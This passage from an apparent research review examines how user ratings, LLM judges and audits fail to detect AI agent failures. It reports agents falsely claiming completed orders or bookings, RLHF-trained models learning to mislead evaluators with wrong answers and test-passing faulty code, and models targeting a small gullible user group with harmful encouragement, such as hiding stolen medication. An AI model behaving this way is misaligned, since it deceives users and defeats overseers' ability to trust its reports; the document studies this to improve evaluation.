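With only 40 satisfactory conversations, the margin of error on this comparison is about 18 percentage points, so a moderate relationship could have gone undetected. The full seven-point scale gives a more precise estimate. On that scale, ratings and success had a correlation of −0.147, with a 95% interval from about −0.30 to 0.01, which almost excludes a positive relationship in this sample.

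The raters agreed with each other quite closely (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement), so they weren't answering at random. They also rated respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would return, and none of these ratings predicted success either. These four ratings add little independent evidence, because people who liked a conversation tended to rate it highly on everything.

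The panel's instructions partly explain this. Bodhwani and colleagues told the panel to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics", and didn't show it the tool calls. In one conversation, a customer asked the agent to change all his pending T-shirt orders to a purple V-neck. The agent reported that both changes were complete, and the customer left content. The agent had left one of the orders unchanged, but nothing in the messages showed this, and the panel gave the conversation an average rating of 5.5.

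### Conversations cut off mid-task

Bodhwani and colleagues also ran 12 versions of one agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and deliberately broke four of them to see how ratings respond to known faults. The panel's 150 conversations seem to come from these 12 versions.

One of the four broken versions had to stop after six steps. A typical retail task requires the agent to verify the customer's identity, find the order, make the change and confirm it, so the conversation ended before the agent could change anything, and this version completed none of its tasks. The panel still gave it an average rating of 4.64, the second highest of all 12 versions, just behind a working version with 4.67. The paper's main text presents 4.64 as the score of a single transcript, but its table shows that it is the version's average. Each version had only about a dozen rated conversations, so the exact ranking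 is uncertain.

The other three broken versions scored between 2.69 and 3.12. Their tight limits on the length of each output could cut a message off in the middle, which a reader can see. In the six-step version, each message was polite and helpful, and only the action was missing.

The developer can catch this kind of fault simply by recording whether each conversation reached a normal end. Across the 12 versions, normal endings correlated with success at 0.87, slightly better than the supervisor judge's scores (0.80). But this check only detects failures in conversations that stop early, and among the 25 agents in the main comparison, 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally.

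### A judge that sees the tool calls

The supervisor judge was more informative than the panel. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 4.8 in both roles:

| Rater | Conversations | Failed, among those rated satisfactory | Failed, in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 150 | 57.5% | 57.3% |
| LLM shopper | The same 150 | 59.5% | 57.3% |
| LLM supervisor | The same 150 | 47.6% | 57.3% |
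| LLM shopper | About 3,700 | 32.7% | 40.2% |
| LLM supervisor | About 3,700 | 20.0% | 40.2% |

In the main comparison, conversations had half the risk of failure when the supervisor approved them. The counts behind these percentages imply that the supervisor approved about 53% of the successful conversations and 20% of the failed ones. If those rates held for an agent that fails 10% of the time, about 4% of the approved conversations would be failures. The supervisor would also reject nearly half of the successful conversations, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular task failed.

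The panel's 57.5% and the supervisor's 20.0% come from different samples, so comparing them directly exaggerates the difference. Among the 150 conversations the panel rated, 47.6% of those the supervisor approved had failed. That is still better than the panel's figure, but it is 10 points below the base rate instead of 20. The supervisor also gave the T-shirt conversation 7 out of 7, despite having the record of tool calls.

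Bodhwani and colleagues attribute the supervisor's advantage to the evidence it had. But its instructions also differed from the shopper's, since only the supervisor had to judge whether the agent resolved the task. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing one judge that sees the tool calls but has the shopper's instructions, and another that has the supervisor's instructions but doesn't see the tool calls.

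### Close comparisons between strong agents

Developers mostly use these scores to choose between agents. Across all 25 configurations, the supervisor's average scores put the agents in nearly the same order as their success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94. However, those success rates ranged from 28% to 87%, and agents with very different success rates are easy to rank.

Bodhwani and colleagues therefore compared the agents in pairs. When two agents' success rates differed by at least 10 points, the supervisor preferred the less successful agent in only 2 of 211 pairs. When the difference was smaller, it preferred the less successful agent in 27 of 87 pairs (31%). For example, GPT-5.4 got a higher average score than Claude Opus 4.6 (5.62 versus 5.03), although it completed fewer of its tasks (77% versus 84%). When the difference was below 5 points, the share was 45%, which is close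 to chance.

A developer usually compares a new version with the one it would replace, so most comparisons are between close pairs. Among the better half of the agents in the study, 55% of pairs were this close.

The 31% figure has a 95% interval from 11.6% to 50%. The measured success rates are also uncertain. By the formula in the Claude Code section, reliably telling a 77% success rate from an 84% one takes about 500 tasks per agent, or somewhat fewer if both agents attempt the same tasks, and the benchmark has only 164. So in some of the 27 pairs, the supervisor may have preferred the agent that was actually better, even though its measured success rate was lower.

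Averaging four judges didn't help. The average was also wrong in 27 of the 87 pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. When the researchers let the judge decline to choose between scores that were too close, its error rate fell to 14.8%, but it ranked fewer than half of the close pairs. A developer needs to check the outcome directly for the rest.

The choice of judge can also affect scores. Claude Opus 4.8's scores, relative to GPT-5.5's, were 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. An agent could therefore pass a fixed threshold with one judge and fail with the other, though this comparison can't show which judge is biased.

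### From simulated customers to real ones

Bodhwani and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test with live customers. Their panel read conversations they hadn't taken part in, and language models played the customers. A real customer knows what they wanted and has a reason to care whether they got it.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, came closer to real use. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark in the Amazon study. The participants knew the goal, held the conversation themselves, and answered a direct question about whether the agent had completed the task. They were no more likely to report success when the agent passed the database check (about 67% of conversations) than when it failed (70.6%). They described the other 33% of passing conversations as unsuccessful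 or only partly successful.

This supports the Amazon result but raises doubts about the database check. The check accepts only one final state, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an agent may have solved the customer's problem in another valid way. Earlier audits also found faulty tasks and scoring errors in τ-bench. If τ²-bench has similar errors, some of the conversations counted as failures in the Amazon study may have served the customer well. Such errors would hide part of any relationship between ratings and success, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the supervisor's scores did track the same labels.

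Simulated customers also make the agent's work easier. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the agent's pass rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with some simulated customers. When the agent asked for a name, ZIP code and order number, one person replied "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. People sent messages of three words or fewer 29% of the time, compared with 1% for GPT-4o. They were also less polite and more likely to blame the agent when something went wrong.

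The model that plays the customer can therefore change the result. When Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) changed only the simulated customer in *Lost in Simulation*, the same agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. Simulated customers also sometimes make mistakes. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that a simulated customer changes the task if it reveals information too early, invents facts or stops too soon, even if the final score stays the same.

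Testing with a single simulated customer can also hide differences between groups. Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in four countries. In the United States, the agent succeeded with 50.6% of white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% and 33.4%).

The Amazon team gave its simulated customers six personalities, including impatient, distracted and anxious, to make them more varied. On retail tasks, this lowered the average success rate of the 12 versions from 47% to 27%. Personality also affected the ratings. The agent succeeded equally often with anxious customers and with sceptical hagglers (38%), but the LLM shopper's average scores for the two groups differed by 1.2 points.

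The gap also varied by domain. Among the conversations that the LLM shopper found satisfactory, the agent had failed the task in 24.1% of the retail ones and 62.1% of the airline ones. These ratings come from a model rather than people, and like the panel's 57.5%, the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agents failed overall in each domain. The difference may only mean that the airline tasks were harder.

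Like the panel, a real customer who fills in a survey at the end of a chat may not know whether the agent completed the task. The man with the T-shirts would discover the unchanged order when the wrong shirt arrived, days after giving his rating. A company could detect failures that the survey missed by linking later complaints, returns and repeat calls to the original conversations.

The company could also look for such failures directly by comparing what the agent claimed with what its tools did. This is possible even for live requests, which have no answer key specifying the correct final database. If an agent says it changed two orders but the log shows only one change, something is wrong, whatever the customer thought of the conversation. This check wouldn't catch an agent that misunderstood the request and accurately reported the wrong change.

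### Tutoring and coding

Bodhwani and colleagues repeated the comparison on mathematics tutoring, using conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected from real people. Twelve (38.7%) of 31 conversations that users rated 8 or more out of 10 were incorrect. In one of these, the student had to find the total number of passes when 11 players each pass a ball to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that each player makes 30 passes, but gave the total as 165 instead of 330 and congratulated the student. The student rated the conversation 10 out of 10.

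Here the users themselves were the raters, which makes the result more relevant to real products. But the paper tests the 38.7% against a ceiling of 20% that the researchers chose, and the important comparison is again with the base rate. The full set of 427 tutoring conversations gives a rough estimate of that rate. Students submitted a wrong answer in about 34% of them, calculated from the figures that Dou and colleagues report for each model. The 38.7% comes from 31 conversations, so its margin of error is about 17 points. The tutoring data are therefore consistent both with ratings that carry no information and with ratings that carry some.

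In the same figures, Phi-3 medium, a small model from Microsoft, had the highest share of correct answers (78.8%) but the second-lowest average rating (5.67 out of 10). GPT-4o had almost as many correct answers (77.6%) and the highest rating (8.41). Across all nine models, the correlation between ratings and correct answers is only about 0.1, although nine models are too few to measure it well. Phi-3 medium's low rating may have been fair, because a student who is given the solution can submit the right answer without learning anything. The model sometimes gave away the solution in its first reply, and although Dou and colleagues removed those conversations, it may have done much the same later in others.

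A developer can also raise satisfaction without making the agent much better at its task. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used simulated users to train a coding agent in how to interact. They rewarded correct work, but they also gave the agent a small bonus when all its questions were easy to answer and penalized questions that would take effort to answer. They also rewarded it for following each user's preferences, such as asking one question at a time.

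They then had 33 programmers use this agent, the model it started from, and GPT-5 on the same 100 software problems:

| Agent | Average rating | Problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.45 | 70% |
| After training | 3.75 | 71% |
| GPT-5 | 3.79 | 85% |

Training raised the average rating by 0.30 but the share of resolved problems by only one percentage point, and Sun and colleagues think the gain in satisfaction came mostly from better interaction. With 100 problems per agent, the margin of error on that one point is about 13 points, so training may also have improved the agent's problem-solving. Training clearly changed the agent's behavior. The trained agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents, and users usually thought the number of questions was about right.

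Asking good questions helps the user, so an agent that does it deserves a higher rating. But the rating combines this benefit with success at the task, so a gain in one can hide a deficit in the other. GPT-5 resolved 14 more problems out of 100 than the trained agent, but its average rating was only 0.04 higher.

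## Long tasks: what reviewers and programmers misjudge

People who rated the customer-service conversations in the Amazon study couldn't tell which ones had succeeded, even though the conversations averaged fewer than nine tool calls. Some coding agents work for hours on a single task, so their developers get fewer ratings for the same amount of agent work, and users have far more to check before giving each rating.

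### Feedback per hour of agent work

At a response rate of 5%, the developer receives one rating for every 20 tasks. That is one rating per 100 minutes of agent work if each task takes five minutes, and one per 160 hours if each takes eight hours. Collecting 150 ratings, which was barely enough to compare two versions of OpenHands, would take 250 hours of agent work with the five-minute tasks and 24,000 hours with the eight-hour tasks.

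Long tasks also contain more errors. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 40% of 50-step tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). If only one step is wrong, a reviewer who opens five of the 50 at random has a 10% chance of finding it, and would have to open 40 for an 80% chance.

Checking five random steps finds an error in 4.9% of 50-step tasks (1 − 0.99⁵). It also finds an error in 4.9% of 500-step tasks, although more than 99% of those contain one. A reviewer who checks the same number of steps in every task will therefore report problems equally often, however long the tasks become.

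An agent can correct some of its errors, which greatly reduces the number of tasks that end with one. If it corrects nine out of ten, about 5% of 50-step tasks and 39% of 500-step tasks end with an uncorrected error. Reviewers also choose which steps to check by looking where they expect trouble. This works as long as the bad steps look suspicious.

A single rating at the end of a session doesn't show which step deserved it. In the training formula that Cursor uses, the same reward multiplies the adjustment for every action in the session. If a user gives a low rating to a session with 49 sound steps and one bad one, training makes all 50 less likely. Sound steps also occur in sessions with good ratings, so training corrects this over many sessions, but that takes a lot of data. Suppose skipping a test lowers the chance of a favourable rating from 80% to 70%. By the formula in the Claude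 Code section, to detect this drop the developer needs about 290 rated sessions in which the agent skipped the test and 290 in which it didn't. At a 5% response rate, that is 11,600 sessions, or nearly 93,000 hours of work if each lasts eight hours. Even then, the agent may have skipped the test mostly on hard tasks, which would have received lower ratings anyway.

Cursor's hope for clearer feedback on long tasks depends on how well people can judge a finished piece of work.

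### Wrong answers that reviewers accept

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward model of the kind described in the first section. The researchers had people judge answers from a model before and after this training, without telling them which were which.

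In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run the program and write their own tests. Both groups earned more when they judged correctly.

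For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. They trained one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two models, and the other on judgements of arguments like those in the task.

| | Reading, general reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
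| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed in any of the three. After the task-specific training, the evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than choosing between the two possible answers at random.

The table also shows that, if the share of working programs stayed the same, practically all the additional approvals went to programs that didn't work. Evaluators make an error when they approve a program that fails or reject one that works. Each additional approval therefore removes one error if the program works and adds one if it fails. Approval rose by 14.3 points, and errors rose by almost the same amount, 14.4 points.

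This could happen because of how the model was rewarded for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, incorrect programs often passed all the tests that evaluators wrote, even though those tests weren't used in training. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but the evaluators caught only the original model's mistake. The trained model's incorrect programs also had a more tangled structure and fewer helper functions, so evaluators had to rely on tests rather than reading the code. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the original model's (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly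 more tests.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. This suggests the problem was the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

The percentages come from two 7-billion-parameter models, which were small even in 2024. The programming reward imitated human judgement, although its correlation with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63). The evaluators also hadn't asked for the work and would never use it. A programmer who runs the code every day has more chances to find a fault. But an agent can produce much more in eight hours than one short program, and few users will spend ten minutes testing each function.

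### Programmers' estimates of their own speed

Experienced programmers working on their own projects should be better judges. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 such programmers whether AI saved them time. The programmers had contributed to their projects for five years on average, and they brought 246 tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features.

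A simulated coin toss decided whether the programmer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They defined each task before the toss, because with AI they might otherwise split their work into more pieces or write longer code, which would look like extra output. They recorded how long each task took, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review.

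Before starting, the programmers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated that the reduction had been 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting reductions of 39% and 38%.

These programmers were wrong about whether AI saved them time, even though time is easier to observe than the correctness of a large program. One likely reason is that nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to compare the time they spent with a guess at how long the task would otherwise have taken. Users who rate an agent have the same difficulty.

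When a developer compares two versions of an agent, the error cancels only if it is the same for both. It will differ if one version merely feels faster, for instance because it shows more of its progress.

AI tools improved quickly after the trial, and in August 2025 METR began another with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning programmers 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. For the new programmers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR writes the first result as a "speedup of -18%". The review *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes the estimate for the returning programmers as essentially unchanged, which seems to overlook that it had changed from a slowdown to a speedup.

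Neither result clearly differs from zero, and METR doesn't trust the estimates. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the toss assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made more people unwilling to take part. Some programmers worked on something else while their agents ran, so they couldn't say exactly how long a task had taken.

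Withheld tasks can distort the average. Suppose that all tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for 40% of them and adds 10% to the time for the rest. The true average is a 14% reduction, but if programmers hold back half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a reduction of only 5%. METR thinks that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

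The earlier trial had some of this problem too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant says they didn't submit tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Leaving those tasks out may have made the measured slowdown larger than it would have been across all their work. It is less likely to explain why the programmers misjudged the tasks they did submit.

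METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median answer was that AI made them three times as fast, but they reported that it raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would show well enough. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value.

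METR then looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results for two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. As with ratings, few people responded to the survey, only about 2% of those METR emailed.

### Activity compared with finished output

Developers can count what programmers do with an agent's code instead of asking for their opinions. For example, they can count merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been added to the main version of the program. Somebody presumably decided that each merged change was good enough, but developers can't tell much from the count about how carefully anyone checked it.

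In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told his engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 programmers there. The monthly number per active programmer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The main estimate, which compares each programmer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased the number 1.46-fold. The paper treats the exact size of this effect as uncertain because programmers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

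A target can encourage people to inflate the count, so He and colleagues checked whether programmers had split their work into smaller pieces. Programmers had not done this; the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the additional pull requests contained proportionally more features and bug fixes than routine maintenance. He and colleagues did not measure how valuable the additional code was.

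Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Because the median change also grew, the amount of code per reviewer may have risen about three and a half times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
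| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month before and after, but afterward approved about twice as many without comment. A developer who judged the agents by how often programmers merged the agents' work would have seen little change, even though people now scrutinized each merge less.

Less scrutiny didn't produce an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and programmers didn't follow AI-written changes with unusually many bug fixes. Within the same month, AI-written changes were about as likely as others to receive a human review and took about 20% longer to merge after that review, so reviewers weren't just approving them automatically. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that nobody has fixed yet, service failures,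 and code that is hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* cites less reassuring figures from the analytics company Faros AI. Across 22,000 programmers, review time, bugs per programmer and incidents per pull request all grew several times faster than individual output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the extra code further, to the point where it reaches the public. They studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, comparing each one who adopted AI with a similarly active programmer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the estimated effect of using code completion, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work on their own:

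| Measure | Level after adoption, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps generally rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. More of the new apps failed to attract even a modest number of users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

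The paper attributes the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. In its model, more code and more human effort are poor substitutes for each other, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If the two have equal weight at some stage, which is an assumption made here for simplicity, the output of that stage is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

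X is the code that arrives from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling X raises Y by 21%, but even an unlimited X raises Y by only 26%, because human effort becomes the constraint.

Slow growth in releases therefore doesn't show that the agent's code is bad. An excellent agent would face the same constraint, and a release can contain more than it used to. Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and their data exclude software that companies write for their own use. Still, the figures show that a developer can't infer finished work from a rise in accepted code. Epoch AI found a more favourable sign in OpenAI's public repository for its Codex agent, where individual contributors, on a small but growing share of days, merge changes that would take an experienced programmer more than 24 hours without AI. However, three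 AI models estimated those times, and a change that would take long to write isn't necessarily valuable.

### Ratings after the consequences are known

Wen and colleagues' evaluators had to predict whether a program would work. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead asked people to rate a chatbot again after learning how its advice turned out.

The study's 200 participants shopped for items such as televisions with a chatbot's help. Each had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but only the chatbot had the product details. Participants asked it questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service. Buyers then found out whether the item met their requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could return their purchases. Half of the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained on ratings given after the outcome. In training,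 a language model supplied the ratings in place of customers.

| Chatbot trained on | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly equal immediate ratings, with the worse one slightly ahead. In one example, none of the televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that two did, while the other said that none did.

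A developer would also need far fewer of the second ratings to detect the difference. Given how much these ratings varied, about 25 per chatbot would give an 80% chance of detecting it. So a developer could ask later even if far fewer users responded. If only 0.5% of users answered a question sent a week after the task, 5,000 tasks per version would supply 25 answers. Two versions of a coding agent would usually differ less than these two chatbots, so comparing them would take more answers.

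In RLHS (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), a language model simulates the purchase of a television and its outcome, since nobody buys one during training. The evaluator sees this outcome when rating the chatbot. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating if the developer leaves its sales talk out of the simulator's prompt. When evaluators have to imagine the outcome instead, the chatbot's claims influence what they imagine.

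Outcomes are harder to simulate for software than for shopping. A buyer can learn at once whether a television has 8K resolution, but the effects of a code change may emerge over months and depend on changes that other people make later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that processes with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Developers could avoid simulation by asking real users later, but their answers would come too late for Cursor's five-hour training cycle. They are more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to keep a new reward, and for testing whether immediate ratings predict later ones. In the shopping study, immediate ratings tracked real benefit for the chatbot trained on outcomes but had no significant relationship with benefit for the other chatbot.

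### AI critiques, intermediate checks and audits

Another remedy is to give the reviewer a critique written by AI. Some of the evidence comes from the review of scientific papers, which are also long and hard to check. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Of the points that only AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct. A panel of three AI reviewers examined most of the same parts of a paper as a human panel but made only 46.3% of the human panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two people, so a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second person would.

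A good critique helps only if the reviewer acts on it. For its 2026 meeting, the AI conference AAAI provided AI reviews alongside human ones. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9% of survey respondents found them useful, but only 13.8% said that an AI review had changed their view of a paper. Nearly half thought the AI had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. These results support using AI reviews in addition to human ones, but at the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviews partly replaced human ones.

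Papers also differ from agent work because a paper's author usually hasn't been through training that rewards getting past that particular reviewer. Wen and colleagues note that most research on AI assistance for reviewers hasn't tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind that training on approval leaves behind.

Checking work at intermediate points gives a reviewer less to examine at a time. In the 50-step task with a 1% chance of error at each step, suppose a reviewer checks the work after every ten steps and has the agent redo any block in which they find a mistake. If each check catches 80% of faulty blocks, the share of tasks that end with an error falls from 40% to about 10%. If each check catches only 20%, the share falls to 33%. A single check at the end would do nearly as well as the intermediate checks if it also caught 80% of faulty tasks. But a person can probably examine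 ten steps more thoroughly than 50, and when they find a mistake, the agent has to redo only ten steps instead of starting again. Judging each block separately also narrows down which step was at fault.

These checks interrupt the user five times, and people give an agent an eight-hour task partly so that they can do something else. Programs can do some of the checks instead, for example by running tests after each block. But if the agent's training rewards passing those tests, the developer also needs tests that the reward doesn't use, because Wen and colleagues' model learned to write incorrect programs that passed simple tests.

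The last remedy is to have experts audit a random sample of finished tasks. Random selection avoids the bias that comes from users choosing whether to leave a rating. The sample also includes tasks whose users noticed nothing wrong, so the audits can measure the satisfaction–success gap directly. However, they are expensive. To reliably detect a rise in failures from 20% to 30% between two versions, a developer needs about 290 audits of each, or nearly 1,200 hours of expert work in total at two hours per audit.

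Prediction-powered inference, which the OpenHands team used to handle missing ratings, can reduce the number of audits needed. An LLM judge scores every task, and the audits correct the average of its scores. Selecting audits at random satisfies the method's main assumption, which the OpenHands ratings did not satisfy. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.7 with the experts' verdicts and there are many unaudited tasks, about 150 audits per version give the same precision as 290 would without the judge.

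Auditors need enough time, or they will make the same mistakes as other reviewers. Suppose two versions of an agent each fail on 40% of tasks, and auditors accept 29.6% of the first version's failures and 47.9% of the second's, the rates Wen and colleagues measured for programs before and after training. The audit would find failures in 28% of the first version's tasks and 21% of the second's, so the second would look better although they fail equally often. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples can also be misled. To estimate how many failures the auditors miss, a developer could include tasks with known faults, or have a second group examine some of the same tasks without a time limit.

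Random audits are also a poor way to find rare failures. If an agent does serious damage in one task out of 10,000, a sample of 100 tasks has only a 1% chance of including one of those failures, however good the auditors are.

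## Simulated users: manipulation aimed at a small group

Random audits rarely catch rare failures, and user ratings can make these failures worse if the affected users like what the agent does to them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how this could happen by training small language models on ratings from simulated users. When only 2% of the users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognise them and gave everyone else acceptable answers. By contrast, the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, which was trained partly on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, flattered so many people that users noticed within days.

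### Four settings and a training loop

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta that had already had safety training. Williams and colleagues put it in four settings:

- a therapy chatbot, whose users described problems such as gambling or drug use
- a booking agent, whose booking tool returned errors that the user couldn't see
- a general chatbot, whose users asked whether to try something risky for the first time, such as smoking
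- a chatbot answering political questions that hinted at the user's own views

Another copy of the same model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the risky-advice setting, where GPT-4o-mini did both. In the therapy setting, the simulated users wanted encouragement and rated the chatbot highly for giving it. In the booking setting, they tended to give low ratings when the agent admitted an error.

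In each round, the model held 160 conversations. The researchers treated the ten with the highest ratings as thumbs-up and the ten with the lowest as thumbs-down. They then trained the model to produce more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, and began the next round with the updated model.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was considering selling medication from work to pay for tickets. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to replace the stock so nobody would notice. The booking agent claimed failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk the user out of the trip. The risky-advice chatbot left out the drawbacks, and the political one agreed with extreme opinions. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

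### Recognising the 2%

At first, all the simulated users rewarded harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this least realistic for therapy, where many people would value honest advice, so they divided the therapy users into two groups. One group, the "gameable" users, rewarded encouragement. Notes at the start of each conversation described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful plans only when the notes suggested a gameable user, and it did so even when these users made up just 2% of the total.

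A simple calculation shows why recognition matters. Suppose that encouragement raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l, and that a share p of users are gameable. A model that can't tell them apart gains from encouraging everyone only if:

p × g > (1 − p) × l

With p at 2%, manipulating every user benefits the model only if the gain is more than 49 times the loss. A model that recognises gameable users can manipulate only them and avoid the loss, so it benefits from any gain at all.

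The training loop also gave rare users extra influence. About three of every 160 conversations would involve gameable users, but if all three conversations received top ratings, they would make up three of the ten positive examples. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, point out that such selection can bring even an unlikely harmful strategy into training. Real thumbs ratings could be similarly biased if people rate more often when a chatbot tells them what they want to hear.

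The model could also identify gameable users when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In another test, the only visible difference between the groups was their favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage users who liked red but not those who liked blue. When the notes and opening messages were the same for both groups, the model relied on the conversation itself, and gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with others. However, half of the users in these tests were gameable, so the results don't show that a model could learn such cues if only 2% were.

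### Why the average improves

Suppose approval among the 2% rises from 50% to 100% and stays the same among everyone else. Overall approval rises by one percentage point, so the new version looks better. Unlike the diluted faults in Claude Code, which lowered average approval, this manipulation raises it. As with GPT-4o's flattery, a larger A/B test only makes the false improvement more convincing.

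A developer who broke the ratings down by group would need only a few dozen from the affected group to see the jump from 50% to 100%, but might conclude that the agent had learned to help people it used to serve badly. The developer also has to compare what the agent did for each group.

Reading conversations at random is unlikely to help either. Suppose one conversation in 100 is about a personal problem of this kind, and 2% of those involve a gameable user. Then one conversation in 5,000 is affected, and the developer would have to read about 15,000 for a 95% chance of finding one.

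### Safety training, filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. The therapy chatbot remained harmful even when these examples made up 75% of the training data.

They then used GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that got through.

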